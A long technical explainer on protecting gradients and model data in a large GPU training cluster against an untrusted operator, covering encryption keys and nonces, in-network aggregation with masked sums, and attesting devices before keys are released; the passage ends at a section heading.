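A long counter does not make it safe to keep one key for years. The mathematical guarantee that AES-GCM hides its contents weakens as one key encrypts more 16-byte blocks, and the guarantee is worthless by about 2^64 blocks. One port at full speed would take 93 years to encrypt that many, but if all 8,208 ports used the same key directly, together they would do so in about four days.

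Cautious designers stop using a key far earlier. The TLS 1.3 standard, which protects web traffic, recommends a limit of about 24 million full-size records per key, or 390 GB. An 800 Gb/s port sends that much in about four seconds. The TLS limit leaves a very wide safety margin, so a training cluster could reasonably accept a higher limit. NVIDIA tells users of its confidential GPUs to consult research on this "cryptographic wear out" and decide what risk they can accept. The developer should limit the data sent under each key as well as the number of packets.

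If a NIC restarts after a crash and resets its nonce counter to zero while keeping its old key, it repeats every nonce it used before. Each restarted endpoint therefore needs a new key before it sends anything. Restarts will be routine, because the example cluster loses a GPU about every five hours.

### Keys for 8,208 endpoints

A network with n endpoints has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The example cluster's 8,208 network ports therefore form 8,208 × 8,207 / 2, or about 33.7 million pairs. With a separate key for each direction, they would need 67.4 million keys. Each NIC would hold 16,414 keys, one for sending to and one for receiving from each of its 8,207 peers. If software opened 16 connections per pair and gave each its own keys, a NIC would need more than 260,000 keys.

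A NIC can keep only part of this state on the chip. When it needs a key that isn't stored there, it has to fetch the key from the host's memory, and the delay can slow every GPU waiting for the same all-reduce.

Most training jobs do not need every pair of GPUs to communicate. If each GPU exchanges gradients only with its 113 counterparts in the other racks, the cluster uses 72 × 114 × 113 / 2 pairs, or about 464,000. A ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends only to its neighbour, uses 8,208. The number of pairs grows again when a mixture-of-experts model spans several racks and any GPU may have to send to any other.

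Creating keys only when two endpoints first communicate therefore saves a great deal of state in a regular job. However, it delays first contact, which would be awkward in the middle of a step. The job can avoid this with a short warm-up that makes every connection it will later use.

With PSP, a receiving NIC can derive whichever key it needs from a master key. Rotating the master key replaces all of the receiver's keys at once, but its senders then need new ones.

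A group key needs the least storage, but the nonce has to include the sender's identity, or any two of the 8,208 NICs that had sent the same number of packets would use the same nonce. Any member of the group may also be able to derive the others' keys, so one compromised NIC could read the whole job's traffic and forge packets from any sender. The developer has to replace the group key when a device leaves. At the example cluster's failure rate, the key service must deliver a new key to thousands of endpoints several times a day, after checking that each is still entitled to it.

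A developer might combine these methods by giving each of the 72 sets of matching GPUs its own group key. A compromised NIC would then expose one seventy-second of the gradients.

### Losing packets and receiving them late

MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet attach an authentication tag to each packet, so a receiver can decrypt a packet even if the one before it is missing, which suits RDMA. TLS instead encrypts a stream in order, so one lost packet holds up everything after it.

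To block replays, an IPsec receiver records which recent counter values it has received and rejects any packet older than its window. At 66.7 million packets a second, a window of 1,024 packets covers only 15 microseconds. If switches spread one transfer over several paths and one path is congested, a genuine packet can easily arrive later than that. The receiver discards it and the sender transmits it again, which looks like the effect of a faulty cable. PSP leaves replay protection to the transport above it, and Ultra Ethernet's transport accepts packets out of order and discards duplicates.

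A developer should not turn off replay protection to avoid the problem. RDMA writes each packet to a fixed address, so an attacker who resent an old packet might overwrite a new gradient with a stale one, and the GPUs would then apply a wrong update without reporting an error. Code that encrypts in the GPU should cover the sender, the training step and the position in the message with its authentication tag, so that the receiver rejects data from an earlier step.

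### The claim of 800 Gb/s

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA software provides end-to-end encryption at up to 800 Gb/s without using the host's CPU. Pipeline reports the same figure and that circuits in BlueField-4, the DPU of the Vera Rubin generation, perform DOCA's security functions. Neither report specifies a protocol, packet size or number of keys, or gives a measurement.

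A BlueField-4 has a full speed of 800 Gb/s, so the claim amounts to line-rate encryption on one DPU. The example cluster has older BlueField-3 DPUs, which reach at most 400 Gb/s, and its gradients go through ConnectX-8 NICs instead. Even in a Vera Rubin rack, most of the traffic would go through ConnectX-9 NICs rather than the DPU. StorageReview reports that these NICs give each GPU 1.6 TB/s, evidently a misprint for 1.6 Tb/s. If a tray still has four GPUs and one DPU, as in the GB300 rack, the GPUs can send data eight times as fast as the DPU can encrypt it.

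The claim may apply to the ConnectX-9 too. BlueField-4 contains one, so the same circuits may well be in the NICs that serve the GPUs. NVIDIA has made the ConnectX-9's data path programmable so that AI companies can write their own algorithms for moving data. This helps performance, but it adds code to the TCB if the NIC handles plaintext.

The "up to 800 Gb/s" figure probably includes the bytes that encryption adds. PSP adds 40 bytes to each packet, including its extra header. That uses 2.6% of the link with 1,500-byte packets, leaving 779 Gb/s for everything else, and 1% with 4,096-byte packets. In the example job, the 2.6% overhead would lengthen the 1.1-second transfer by about 30 milliseconds, which is small compared with the delay from sending gradients through the CPU.

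A buyer should ask for all-reduce results with encryption on and off, measured on the NICs that will carry the gradients. The test should use both 256-byte and 4,096-byte packets, since a port at full speed handles about 390 million of the smaller packets per second. It should also use keys for thousands of peers and include deliberate packet loss, because encryption is harder under these conditions than with one connection and large packets.

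### What an observer can still learn

Encryption hides the contents of a packet but not its size, its timing or the machines at either end. Training traffic is so regular that an operator can learn a lot from these. An operator who saw each GPU in the example cluster send 110 GB per step could guess that an all-reduce sends each gradient about twice, then halve the figure and divide by four bytes per gradient. That gives 13.75 billion parameters per GPU, or 990 billion for a rack of 72, which is almost exactly the size of the model.

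The pattern of connections also shows how the developer has split the model. Traffic between racks that flows only between matching GPUs suggests data parallelism, while traffic from each rack to the next suggests a pipeline. The gap between bursts gives the length of a training step, and a long pause followed by heavy storage traffic suggests that the run restarted. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount sent to each GPU may indicate which experts are used most, and that depends on the training data.

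MACsec hides IP addresses on the cable but not from the switches. IPsec and PSP leave the addresses readable, and PSP can also leave part of the transport header unencrypted so that the network can balance traffic. The developer can pad transfers to disguise their size, but rounding 110 GB up to 120 GB would add 9% to the gradient traffic and blur the operator's estimate of the model's size only slightly. Hiding the schedule would mean sending dummy traffic constantly, and the operator could still infer the timing of training steps from the building's power consumption. Most developers will probably have to accept that the operator knows roughly how large the model is and how training is going.

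### How a plaintext fallback shows

Many systems can treat encryption as preferred instead of required. If the two ends then fail to agree on a key, they send plaintext, and the training job carries on. The developer should require encryption, so that a failed exchange stops the traffic, and should look for these signs:

| Observation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| NCCL's log marks a connection "GDRDMA" | NIC is reading GPU memory directly, so check that the GPU is really in confidential mode |
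| NIC's count of encrypted packets stays flat while its traffic grows | traffic is bypassing the encryption |
| A capture at a switch shows ordinary RDMA headers where IPsec or PSP should hide them | NIC is sending plaintext |
| Speed is identical with encryption on and off | the extra bytes may be missing, though small differences are hard to measure |
| Job continues after one end receives a wrong key | the endpoints have fallen back to plaintext |

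The wrong-key test is the most useful of these because it checks the behaviour directly. The developer should run it separately on each type of connection, including storage. NIC counters and switch captures are weaker evidence when the operator is the adversary, because the operator controls the NICs and switches.

None of these signs would reveal that data sat in shared memory as plaintext before the NIC encrypted it correctly. The developer can check for this from inside the virtual machine with a test program that fills a gradient with a known pattern, starts an all-reduce and searches the machine's shared memory while the transfer runs. If the program finds the pattern, the host could have read it too.

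## Adding up gradients over an encrypted network

Some network switches can add up gradients as they pass through, which nearly halves the data each GPU has to send for a large all-reduce. A switch has to read the gradients to do this, which it can't do if only the GPUs hold the keys. Adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts gives a meaningless result, and the receiver's tag check fails. The developer can trust the switches with plaintext, have the GPUs do the adding, or use a form of encryption that lets ciphertexts be added.

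### Two ways to compute an all-reduce

NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, supports several methods of adding up gradients. *NCCL Performance*, an online guide, lists ring and tree methods, in which GPUs do the adding, and others in which NVSwitch chips or network switches do it.

A ring of N GPUs takes 2(N − 1) steps to add up D bytes of gradients per GPU, and each GPU sends a chunk of D/N bytes in every step. Each GPU therefore sends 2(N − 1)/N × D bytes in total. With eight GPUs and 10 GB of gradients, each chunk is 1.25 GB and each GPU sends 14 of them, or 17.5 GB. If a switch does the adding, each GPU sends its 10 GB once and receives 10 GB of totals.

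The saving approaches half as N grows. In the example job, having the switches add the gradients would cut the 1.1-second transfer between racks to about 0.56 seconds. A ring of 114 GPUs also needs 226 sequential steps. A tree of GPUs needs far fewer steps but sends as much data in total as a ring.

### How SHARP adds inside the network

NVIDIA's system for adding gradients inside network switches is SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. On InfiniBand, management software arranges the switches as a tree. Each server sends its gradient packets to the nearest switch, which adds the matching packets from its servers and passes one partial sum up the tree. The top switch completes the total and sends it back down. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of computing in networks, explains that arithmetic units in the switches do the addition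 at line rate. Gradients suit this design because they come in long lists, which spread the delay of the arithmetic over a lot of data.

NVLink SHARP (NVLS), the version in NVSwitch chips, works differently because GPUs on NVLink read and write one another's memory directly. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) divides an NVLS all-reduce into four phases:

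1. The GPUs wait until all of them have their data ready.
2. Each GPU takes responsibility for one part of the list and requests that part from all the GPUs. The switch copies the request to each of them, adds up the replies and returns the total.
3. Each GPU broadcasts its finished part, and the switch delivers a copy to every other GPU.
4. The GPUs wait until all the writes are visible.

The totals make a redundant trip from the switch to a GPU and back before the other GPUs receive them. In the eight-GPU example, each GPU sends 10 GB of inputs in the second phase and 1.25 GB of totals in the third, or 11.25 GB in all, well below the ring's 17.5 GB.

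### What the saving is worth in training

There are few good recent measurements of this saving in training. Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023), in *HEAR*, cite earlier studies in which adding in the network cut latency by a factor of 3 to 18 and made applications 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast. Those studies used older hardware and a variety of programs, so they are a poor guide to a current training run. The example job could save at most 0.55 seconds per step, and less if it sums gradients while it computes.

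Blackwell's confidential mode disables multicast, which NVLS needs, so all-reduces fall back to rings or trees over encrypted NVLink. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured training on eight-GPU servers at Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential mode. Throughput fell by 21% when training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on B300s, and by 18% when training all the weights of Gemma 4 31B on H200s. But they switched the whole confidential system on and off, including the CPU's memory encryption, and used a different model on each server, so their results don't isolate the loss from disabling multicast.

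They also found that confidential mode adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, where NVLink carries plaintext. They conclude that the delay comes from setting up each operation in NVIDIA's closed firmware, not from encrypting the link. The delay therefore shows that confidential mode is on, but it is weak evidence that NVLink is encrypted.

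The fixed delay matters most for small all-reduces. An eight-GPU ring has 14 steps, so the delay could add 140 to 210 microseconds per all-reduce if every step incurs it in full. Sending 17.5 GB over NVLink takes about 19 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly matter. But a 1 MB all-reduce, which normally takes about 2 microseconds to send, would take roughly a hundred times as long. Tensor parallelism creates many all-reduces this small.

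### Trusting the switch

A developer can let the switches decrypt the gradients, add them and re-encrypt the sum. Each switch first has to attest its firmware and settings to the verifier, then agree on a key with each neighbour. When a packet arrives, the switch checks its authentication tag, decrypts the numbers and adds them to a partial sum in its own memory. Once every input has arrived, it encrypts the sum with the key it shares with the next neighbour. The attestation also has to cover the debugging ports and the management software, since the operator might be able to use either to read the partial sums.

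This puts the switches in the TCB, which for the example cluster means perhaps 630 scale-out switches. A compromised switch near the servers could read the gradients of all the GPUs below it. The totals are sensitive too, because someone who stole one checkpoint, knew the optimizer's settings and recorded every total from then on could repeat the updates and keep their copy of the model current.

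Chrapek and colleagues object that when a network's routes change, no one knows in advance which switches will do the adding, so all of them would need keys. They also expect decryption and encryption to add latency at every switch. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), an early proposal for adding gradients in switches, considered special circuits for decrypting and re-encrypting, but judged them "likely costly". It suggested that users might forgo encryption for training traffic because training would be so much faster.

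NVSwitch chips are the closest thing today to an attested adding switch. On Hopper, Protected PCIe attests them and lets them handle plaintext. Verma and Drean place Hopper's switches inside the trust boundary and Blackwell's outside it, which they give as the reason Blackwell loses multicast. This supports the view that Blackwell encrypts NVLink from GPU to GPU, although the claim comes from a user of the hardware rather than from NVIDIA. It is less certain that Hopper keeps multicast, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list six multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe too. Unless later drivers have changed this, a Hopper server may have to trust its switches and still be unable to use NVLS.

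### Adding only on the GPUs

When the GPUs do all the adding, each one decrypts the chunk it receives, adds its own gradients, and encrypts the result for the next GPU. Only devices that already handle plaintext can read the gradients, and the AES-GCM tags reveal any change made in transit. The disadvantages are extra traffic and the GPU time spent on adding.

Blackwell works this way in confidential mode, so developers don't have to write new code, at least inside a server. Some software still needs changes. Verma and Drean describe a routine in SGLang, a system for running models, that fell back to slower operations without multicast memory. NVIDIA changed it to use ordinary shared GPU memory.

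The loss depends on the model. Summing data in the switches does little for expert parallelism, because the GPUs send different data to one another and there is nothing to sum. A mixture-of-experts job that spends most of its communication time on this traffic would lose little by keeping the switches out of the TCB.

### Adding inside the rack

A developer can also use NVSwitch chips to add gradients inside each encrypted rack and use GPU-to-GPU encryption between racks. This puts the NVSwitch chips in the TCB but leaves out the scale-out switches, which an operator's staff can usually reach more easily.

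Adding numbers in the NVSwitch would not help sum gradients in the example job. Each rack holds one copy of the model, so GPUs with matching gradients are in different racks. It could still speed up the tensor-parallel sums within a rack, because the GPUs can compute while the switch does the adding.

Smaller models allow more of the adding to happen inside a rack, because more copies fit there. Suppose a rack holds eight copies of a model and each GPU has 10 GB of gradients. The eight GPUs that hold the same part of the model add their gradients over NVLink, after which each holds the totals for a different 1.25 GB. Each then sums only that 1.25 GB with its counterparts in the other 113 racks, sending about 2.5 GB through its NIC. It would have sent 19.8 GB if it had summed all 10 GB in its own ring across the racks. The GPUs can do the adding inside the rack themselves, so a developer can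 get this saving without trusting the NVSwitch chips.

Rubin racks may make adding gradients in the rack more attractive. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the new NVLink switch has 28.8 TB/s of bandwidth and can perform 14.4 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If the bandwidth figure covers both directions, at most 14.4 TB arrives each second, so the switch can add every byte that arrives. It is still unclear whether the switch can add while the rack's encryption is on. If it can, it probably belongs in the TCB, and a buyer should ask for its attestation report.

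### Adding numbers without reading them

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For sums, a simple version is enough, in which each GPU adds a random number, called a mask, to its value, and the GPUs choose masks that add up to zero.

Suppose three GPUs hold 5, 7 and 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. Their masks are 40, 75 and 85, which add up to 200, or 0 modulo 100. The GPUs add their masks to their numbers and send 45, 82 and 96. The switch adds these to get 223, which reduces to 23, the correct total. A mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so someone who sees only the 45 learns nothing about the 5.

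The GPUs can produce these masks from shared secrets. If the secrets are 60, 20 and 45, the first GPU uses 60 − 20 = 40, the second uses 20 − 45 = −25, which is 75 modulo 100, and the third uses 45 − 60 = −15, which is 85. The masks cancel when added because each secret is added once and subtracted once.

The switch learns the total in this version. To hide it, the third GPU can use its secret, 45, as its whole mask and send 56. The switch then gets 45 + 82 + 56 = 183, or 83 modulo 100. The GPUs subtract the first secret, 60, to get 23, but the switch can't without knowing that secret.

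The GPUs need new masks for every sum. If the first GPU sent 5 and later 9 with the same mask, the switch would receive 45 and 49 and could tell that the value had risen by 4. The true total also has to be smaller than the modulus, or it wraps around and comes out wrong.

### HEAR and later work

HEAR (homomorphically encrypted allreduce) is a working system based on this idea. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented it at the supercomputing conference SC in 2023. They assume that the programs run in an environment the user trusts, either a TEE or the servers themselves. They do not trust the NICs or switches, and they assume that the adversary, such as a malicious system administrator, can watch the whole network.

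Each process holds six keys, however large the job is, and uses AES to turn them into masks. Encrypting a number takes two AES calculations, and decrypting it takes one. After each all-reduce, every process advances a shared key so that the masks change. As in the second version of the example, one mask stays on the total until it reaches the receivers. If the masks didn't cancel, each receiver would have to compute every other sender's mask, which would become very slow in a large cluster.

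The HEAR library sits between a program and MPI, the standard communication software for supercomputers, so programs do not need changes. On one core of an older Intel processor, it encrypted integers at 9 GB/s and decrypted them at 18 GB/s. At those speeds, a GPU sending and receiving at 800 Gb/s would need about 17 cores. On Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, HEAR reached 85% of the normal all-reduce speed at its peak and around 80% as the job grew to 1,152 processes. In simulations, it lengthened training steps by 31% for ResNet-152, whose communication consists only of all-reduces, and by 3 to 17.5% for three other models, including GPT-3.

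These tests measured the overhead of masking but not the traffic saved by adding gradients in the switches. If a masked all-reduce runs at 80% of normal speed, sending 10 GB takes as long as sending 12.5 GB without masks, which is still less than the 17.5 GB that the ring sends.

HEAR can sum encrypted integers on existing switches without losing precision or adding bytes, and the ciphertexts stay secure even if the attacker can choose some of the inputs. But gradients are normally floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. HEAR encrypts these with a separate, less secure method.

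This scheme multiplies each number by a random factor instead of adding a mask. In the paper's example, two processes hold 224 and 640, and both multiply by 12,288. The network adds the results, and dividing by 12,288 gives 864, the correct sum. All the processes have to use the same factor for a given position in the list, or the division would not recover the sum. Anyone watching the network can therefore divide one ciphertext by the other and learn that the first value is 35% of the second. Someone who knew one GPU's value could work out the factor and read all the others at that position.

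Chrapek and colleagues claim security for these sums only against an attacker who sees only ciphertexts. They calculate that such an attacker's best guess at a 32-bit number's mantissa succeeds about three times as often as a blind guess, or about once in 2.8 million tries. The method also needs switches with modified arithmetic, because the exponents must wrap around like the last two digits in the example. It can't represent infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the value software uses to mark a failed calculation, and it loses some precision unless each number gets two extra bits.

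For training, a developer would probably do better to convert the gradients to integers with a shared scale. The 2019 proposal for adding gradients in switches also relied on integer sums. The scale has to keep the total from overflowing. With 114 racks and signed 32-bit integers, each GPU's values must stay below about 18.8 million, so any gradient smaller than about one 38-millionth of the largest rounds to zero. The GPUs can reduce this loss by choosing a separate scale for each block of gradients, but they have to agree on the scales over an encrypted channel.

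HEAR does not protect integrity. If a switch changed 45 to 48 in the example, the GPUs would get 26 and could not detect the change. Chrapek and colleagues discuss tags that the network can add up along with the data, but estimate that the tags would more than triple the traffic. In the eight-GPU example, that would be at least 30 GB, compared with 17.5 GB for a ring that already has integrity protection. The researchers know of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

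A secret checksum might verify integer sums with much less overhead, although HEAR does not include one. Suppose the three GPUs hold two values each, (5, 2), (7, 1) and (11, 4), and share secret weights of 3 and 8. Their checksums are 3×5 + 8×2 = 31, then 29 and 65, which the GPUs add to 125 over an ordinary encrypted ring. The switch returns totals of 23 and 7, and 3×23 + 8×7 is also 125. If the switch had returned 26 instead of 23, the result would have been 134. In practice the GPUs would use large random weights, modulo a large prime, and change them for every sum. Only a few bytes per all-reduce would travel outside the fast path, but a developer would have to build and test the scheme.

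Other proposals for adding encrypted gradients suit a training cluster less well. The 2019 proposal suggested Paillier encryption, which lets a switch combine ciphertexts, but Chrapek and colleagues point out that it at least doubles the size of the data, which cancels the whole saving. *NET-SA* (2025) describes a system for separate clients that train a model through a central server. The clients mask their gradients and send the seeds that generate the masks to a switch, which stores them in its registers. The server receives the masked gradients and removes the combined mask. Anyone with access to both the switch and the server could presumably unmask each client's gradients. That may be acceptable when different parties run the two, but the operator of a rented cluster would control both.

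### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for eight GPUs with 10 GB of gradients each.

| Method | Data each GPU sends | Who can read the gradients | Can a bad switch alter the sum unnoticed? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches decrypt and add | 10 GB, or 11.25 GB with NVLS | GPUs and switches | yes | undocumented in confidential mode |
| GPUs add | 17.5 GB | GPUs | no | default on Blackwell servers |
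| Switches add masked integers | 10 GB | GPUs | yes | research software |
| Masked integers with tags | at least 30 GB | GPUs | no | proposal |

The developer should also estimate the share f of each step spent waiting for all-reduces when switches do the adding. Moving the adding to N GPUs lengthens the step by at most f × (N − 2)/N, assuming that the volume of data determines how long an all-reduce takes. For the example job's 114 matching GPUs, the step would be up to 4.9% longer if f is 5%, and up to 29% longer if f is 30%.

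If the operator is the adversary, the GPUs should add up the gradients themselves. When this takes less than about 10% of training time, the slowdown is probably less trouble than attesting hundreds of switches. When it takes more, the developer can first fit more copies of a small enough model into each rack or overlap more of the communication with computation. Masked integers with a secret checksum would be next to try. Against a government or anyone else with physical access, trusting the switches is the worst choice, since an attacker who opens one switch gets the gradients of many GPUs.

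If the developer trusts the operator and worries only about other tenants, it is reasonable to use switches that decrypt gradients and add them, as long as the cables between the switches carry ciphertext. This may also become reasonable for developers worried about remote administrators, once a vendor sells an adding switch that customers can attest.

### How wrong sums show in training

A failed tag check stops the job, but an error inside an adding switch or a masking program can produce a plausible number that every GPU accepts.

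| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, the measure of the model's errors, jumps and gradients grow enormously in one step | masks did not cancel because one GPU used an old key | compare key counters across GPUs |
| A few totals turn into huge values with the wrong sign, more often with more racks | integer totals wrapped around | leave more room in the scale |
| Copies of the model slowly drift apart | GPUs received different totals | compare hashes of the weights across racks |
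| Training looks normal, but totals differ from a GPU-only sum | missing input, faulty switch or tampering | repeat the sum with another method |

One bad sum can do lasting damage because Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. With the common decay setting of 0.999, a single sum 1,000 times too large would keep that parameter's updates unusually small for about 7,000 steps. The loss might recover quickly even though part of the model had almost stopped learning.

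Other errors are hard to detect. If a switch dropped one rack's contribution in the example cluster, the totals would be about 0.9% too small on average, which is too little to notice against the normal variation between batches. Comparing weights would not reveal the error either, because every copy of the model would receive the same wrong total. An attacker who slightly altered a few chosen parameters in every step could escape detection in the same way, so the developer needs a cryptographic check.

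Masking can also hide NaNs. A NaN in one GPU's gradients normally spreads through the sum to every GPU, and the training program stops or skips the step. But when the gradients are converted to integers for masking, the NaN becomes an arbitrary number and goes unnoticed. Each GPU should check for NaNs before masking and share the result with the others.

When comparing two methods, the developer should allow for rounding, because floating-point totals depend on the order of the additions and the precision of the running total. NVIDIA states that a set of low-latency NCCL routines for GPUs joined by NVLink keeps 32-bit running totals, or 16-bit ones for 8-bit data on NVSwitch systems. Other methods may use a different precision. Small differences between a switch's total and a GPU's are therefore normal. Integer totals should match exactly, so any difference in them is a fault or an attack.

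## Verifying every device before the job starts

Encrypting gradients achieves little if a fake or tampered machine holds one of the keys. Even if all 24,624 devices in the example cluster pass their own checks, the developer does not yet know that they form one cluster. A dishonest operator could hide a tampered card by submitting a report from a clean one in another building. So the developer has to check both the devices and the connections between them before the key service releases any keys.

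### From inventory to keys

Vendors document parts of the procedure below, and a developer would have to build the rest.

1. Make an inventory of every device the operator has promised, with its rack, tray and slot, and the firmware and settings it should have. NVIDIA's template for a validated configuration pairs each deployed setting with the evidence for it and the party responsible.
2. Enrol the devices by recording each one's certificate, which links the key built into the device to its manufacturer. A device that someone swaps in later will have a certificate that is not on the list.
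3. Choose the reference values, which are the firmware hashes and settings that the verifier will accept.
4. Send each device a challenge, a new random number that the device must include in its signed report. A recording of an old report cannot contain it.
5. Check each report's signature, certificates and measurements, and ask whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.
6. Check that the devices in each tray and rack belong together and connect as the inventory claims.
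7. Issue each compute tray a short-lived credential for the job, tied to a private key that never leaves the tray's TEE.
8. Release the keys for the network, the training data and any checkpoint to the trays that hold credentials.
9. Repeat the checks during the run, and put replacement devices through the same steps.

Technical documents usually call the challenge in step 4 a nonce, but it has nothing to do with the nonces in AES-GCM.

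### Checking one GPU

GPU reports follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard through which a computer asks a device for its certificates and signed measurements. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, describes the exchange for Hopper. A program in the virtual machine sends the challenge, and the GPU adds it to the report and signs the report with its attestation key. An H100's report contains:

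- the 32-byte challenge
- the 64 measurements
- the versions of the driver and of the GPU's own firmware
- identifiers for the chip and the board
- the signature

NVIDIA's verifier uses the version numbers to choose which reference values to check against. It downloads one reference manifest for the driver and another for the firmware and checks the signatures on both. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails verification.

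NVIDIA runs three online services for verifying devices: one verifies reports, one supplies manifests and one checks whether certificates have been revoked. A developer can also run NVIDIA's verifier locally, which removes only the call to the remote verifier. Intel, which runs its own verification service, points out that the local verifier still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

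A local verifier also returns its result to the virtual machine it runs in. A bare "pass" from that machine proves no more than the driver's ready flag, so the key service needs either the signed report itself or a signed result from a verifier it trusts.

### Evidence from the other devices

The CPU's report covers the virtual machine as well as the chip. On an Intel server, a protected program called the quoting enclave signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The report includes a hash of the software that loaded at launch, so it does not cover anything that starts later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from Kubernetes, where two pods on the same server produce the same attestation even though they run different containers. To cover the training program, the developer has to build it into the measured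 image or have software in that image check it before running it.

On bare metal, the evidence has to cover the whole operating system each tray boots. In this mode, NVIDIA's trust boundary excludes the infrastructure owner but includes the tenant's host software and administrators. The example cluster would probably use this mode.

Switch trays run no tenant software. NVIDIA's guide to the GB200 rack's switch tray, which is probably similar to the GB300's, lists five security chips that each sign a report on one component. The components are the management controller (BMC), a programmable logic chip, the boot firmware of the tray's small CPU, and the two NVSwitch chips. A sixth report comes from a TPM, a standard security chip, and covers the tray's bootloaders and some boot settings.

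The verifier can collect the first five reports by logging in to the tray's BMC over the management network, but the TPM's report is available only through the tray's operating system. In a rented cluster, the operator controls both routes. It cannot forge a signature, but it can withhold a report or pass the request to a different tray. The challenge is optional in the tray's command for requesting a report. If the request leaves it out, the BMC generates one itself, and the developer can't tell a new report from an old one.

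Network cards can attest too. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 NICs, the BlueField-3 DPU and the Rubin-generation NVLink switch chip all produce SPDM reports. NVIDIA's management software documentation describes two separate sources of evidence on a BlueField DPU, one covering its processors and network functions and the other covering its BMC.

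The table counts the reports for the example cluster. It assumes one report per CPU and switch trays like the GB200's.

| Source | Reports from each | One rack | 114 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1 | 72 | 8,208 |
| CPU | 1 | 36 | 4,104 |
| ConnectX-8 NIC | 1 | 72 | 8,208 |
| BlueField-3 DPU | 2 | 36 | 4,104 |
| Switch tray | 6 | 54 | 6,156 |
| Total | | 270 | 30,780 |

The count leaves out the compute trays' management controllers and perhaps 630 scale-out switches. If the verifier took one second per report, it would need eight and a half hours to check the reports one at a time, or about five minutes to check them 100 at a time.

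### Reference values for the network devices

NVIDIA publishes reference values for its network devices in a format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). NVIDIA notes that the format allows both signed and unsigned manifests. A verifier should reject unsigned ones, because otherwise anyone who could replace the file could choose which firmware passes.

A manifest lists only the measurements that affect security. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* describes 51 entries for the Rubin switch chip, 32 of them reserved for later use. The manifest covers 17 of the remaining 19, including firmware hashes, configuration hashes and security version numbers. It also requires the flags for debugging tokens to be clear, so a chip should fail verification if someone has used such a token since the last reset. The other two entries hold settings and token details specific to one chip.

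Certificate formats are not yet uniform. BlueField-3 certificates contain hashes of the device's firmware, but NVIDIA acknowledges that the DPU stores them in a field that the standard reserves for something else. A verifier written strictly to the standard could fail to find them.

### Showing that the devices belong together

In a relay attack, a machine that would fail the check forwards the challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer. The signature is valid and the challenge is new, so the report passes. In a substitution attack, someone swaps out a device after it has passed the check.

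In a compute tray with a confidential virtual machine, the CPU can tie the evidence together:

1. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. It requests a report from each GPU through the encrypted session that its driver has already set up with that GPU.
3. It hashes the verifier's challenge, its public key and the GPU reports together.
4. It puts the hash into a 64-byte field that the CPU's report reserves for the virtual machine's own data, and the CPU signs the report.
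5. The verifier recomputes the hash. If it matches, one signature covers the software, the GPUs and the key that the tray will use from then on.

In RATS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, such a system is called a composite device, and the part that gathers the evidence is called the lead attester. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, also uses the CPU as the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for each server.

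The encrypted session makes a relay much less useful. An operator could still route the whole session to a GPU in another building, where the GPU might be easier to attack physically. But that GPU would do the real work, the data would be encrypted on the way, and the operator could not substitute a fake GPU.

This method depends on the CPU's signing key. TEE.fail (2025) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with a probe on the memory bus, and showed that forged CPU evidence also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation. An attacker with such a key could sign a combined report for an unprotected virtual machine.

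Reports from NICs, DPUs and switch trays are harder to tie to the devices the job uses, because the operator's management hardware can collect them without any session between the device and the tenant. A valid NIC report therefore shows only that a good NIC exists somewhere. The enrolled certificates reduce this risk, since the operator would have to relay a report from the exact card on the list. The remaining risk does not threaten the model's secrecy if the cards carry only ciphertext, but if they encrypt gradients themselves, the virtual machine should set up its own session with each card, as it does with a GPU.

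### Checking the wiring

Protected PCIe includes a check of the wiring between its eight GPUs and four switches. NVIDIA's *Attestation* refers users to a program called ppcie-verifier. Each GPU's report lists the switches it connects to, and each switch's report lists its GPUs, so the program can check that the lists agree. An operator who moved one GPU to a different set of switches would create a mismatch.

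A 72-GPU rack needs more verification. With 18 links per GPU, it has 1,296 links, and the cluster has 147,744. The values that NVIDIA documents for the Rubin switch chip do not include a list of neighbours or a routing table.

Once the trays have passed their checks, a developer could test the connections between GPUs directly. Each GPU would send a random number over NVLink to the next GPU in a ring of 72, and the receiving tray would sign what arrived. All 72 GPUs would then exchange data simultaneously at full speed. A GPU's NIC is only a ninth as fast as its NVLink connection, so if every GPU sustains several hundred gigabytes a second, the operator cannot be relaying the traffic from another rack through those NICs.

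Wiring between racks matters less for secrecy if the GPUs encrypt their gradients, because a wrong cable then only slows or stops the job.

### Trays, racks and the job

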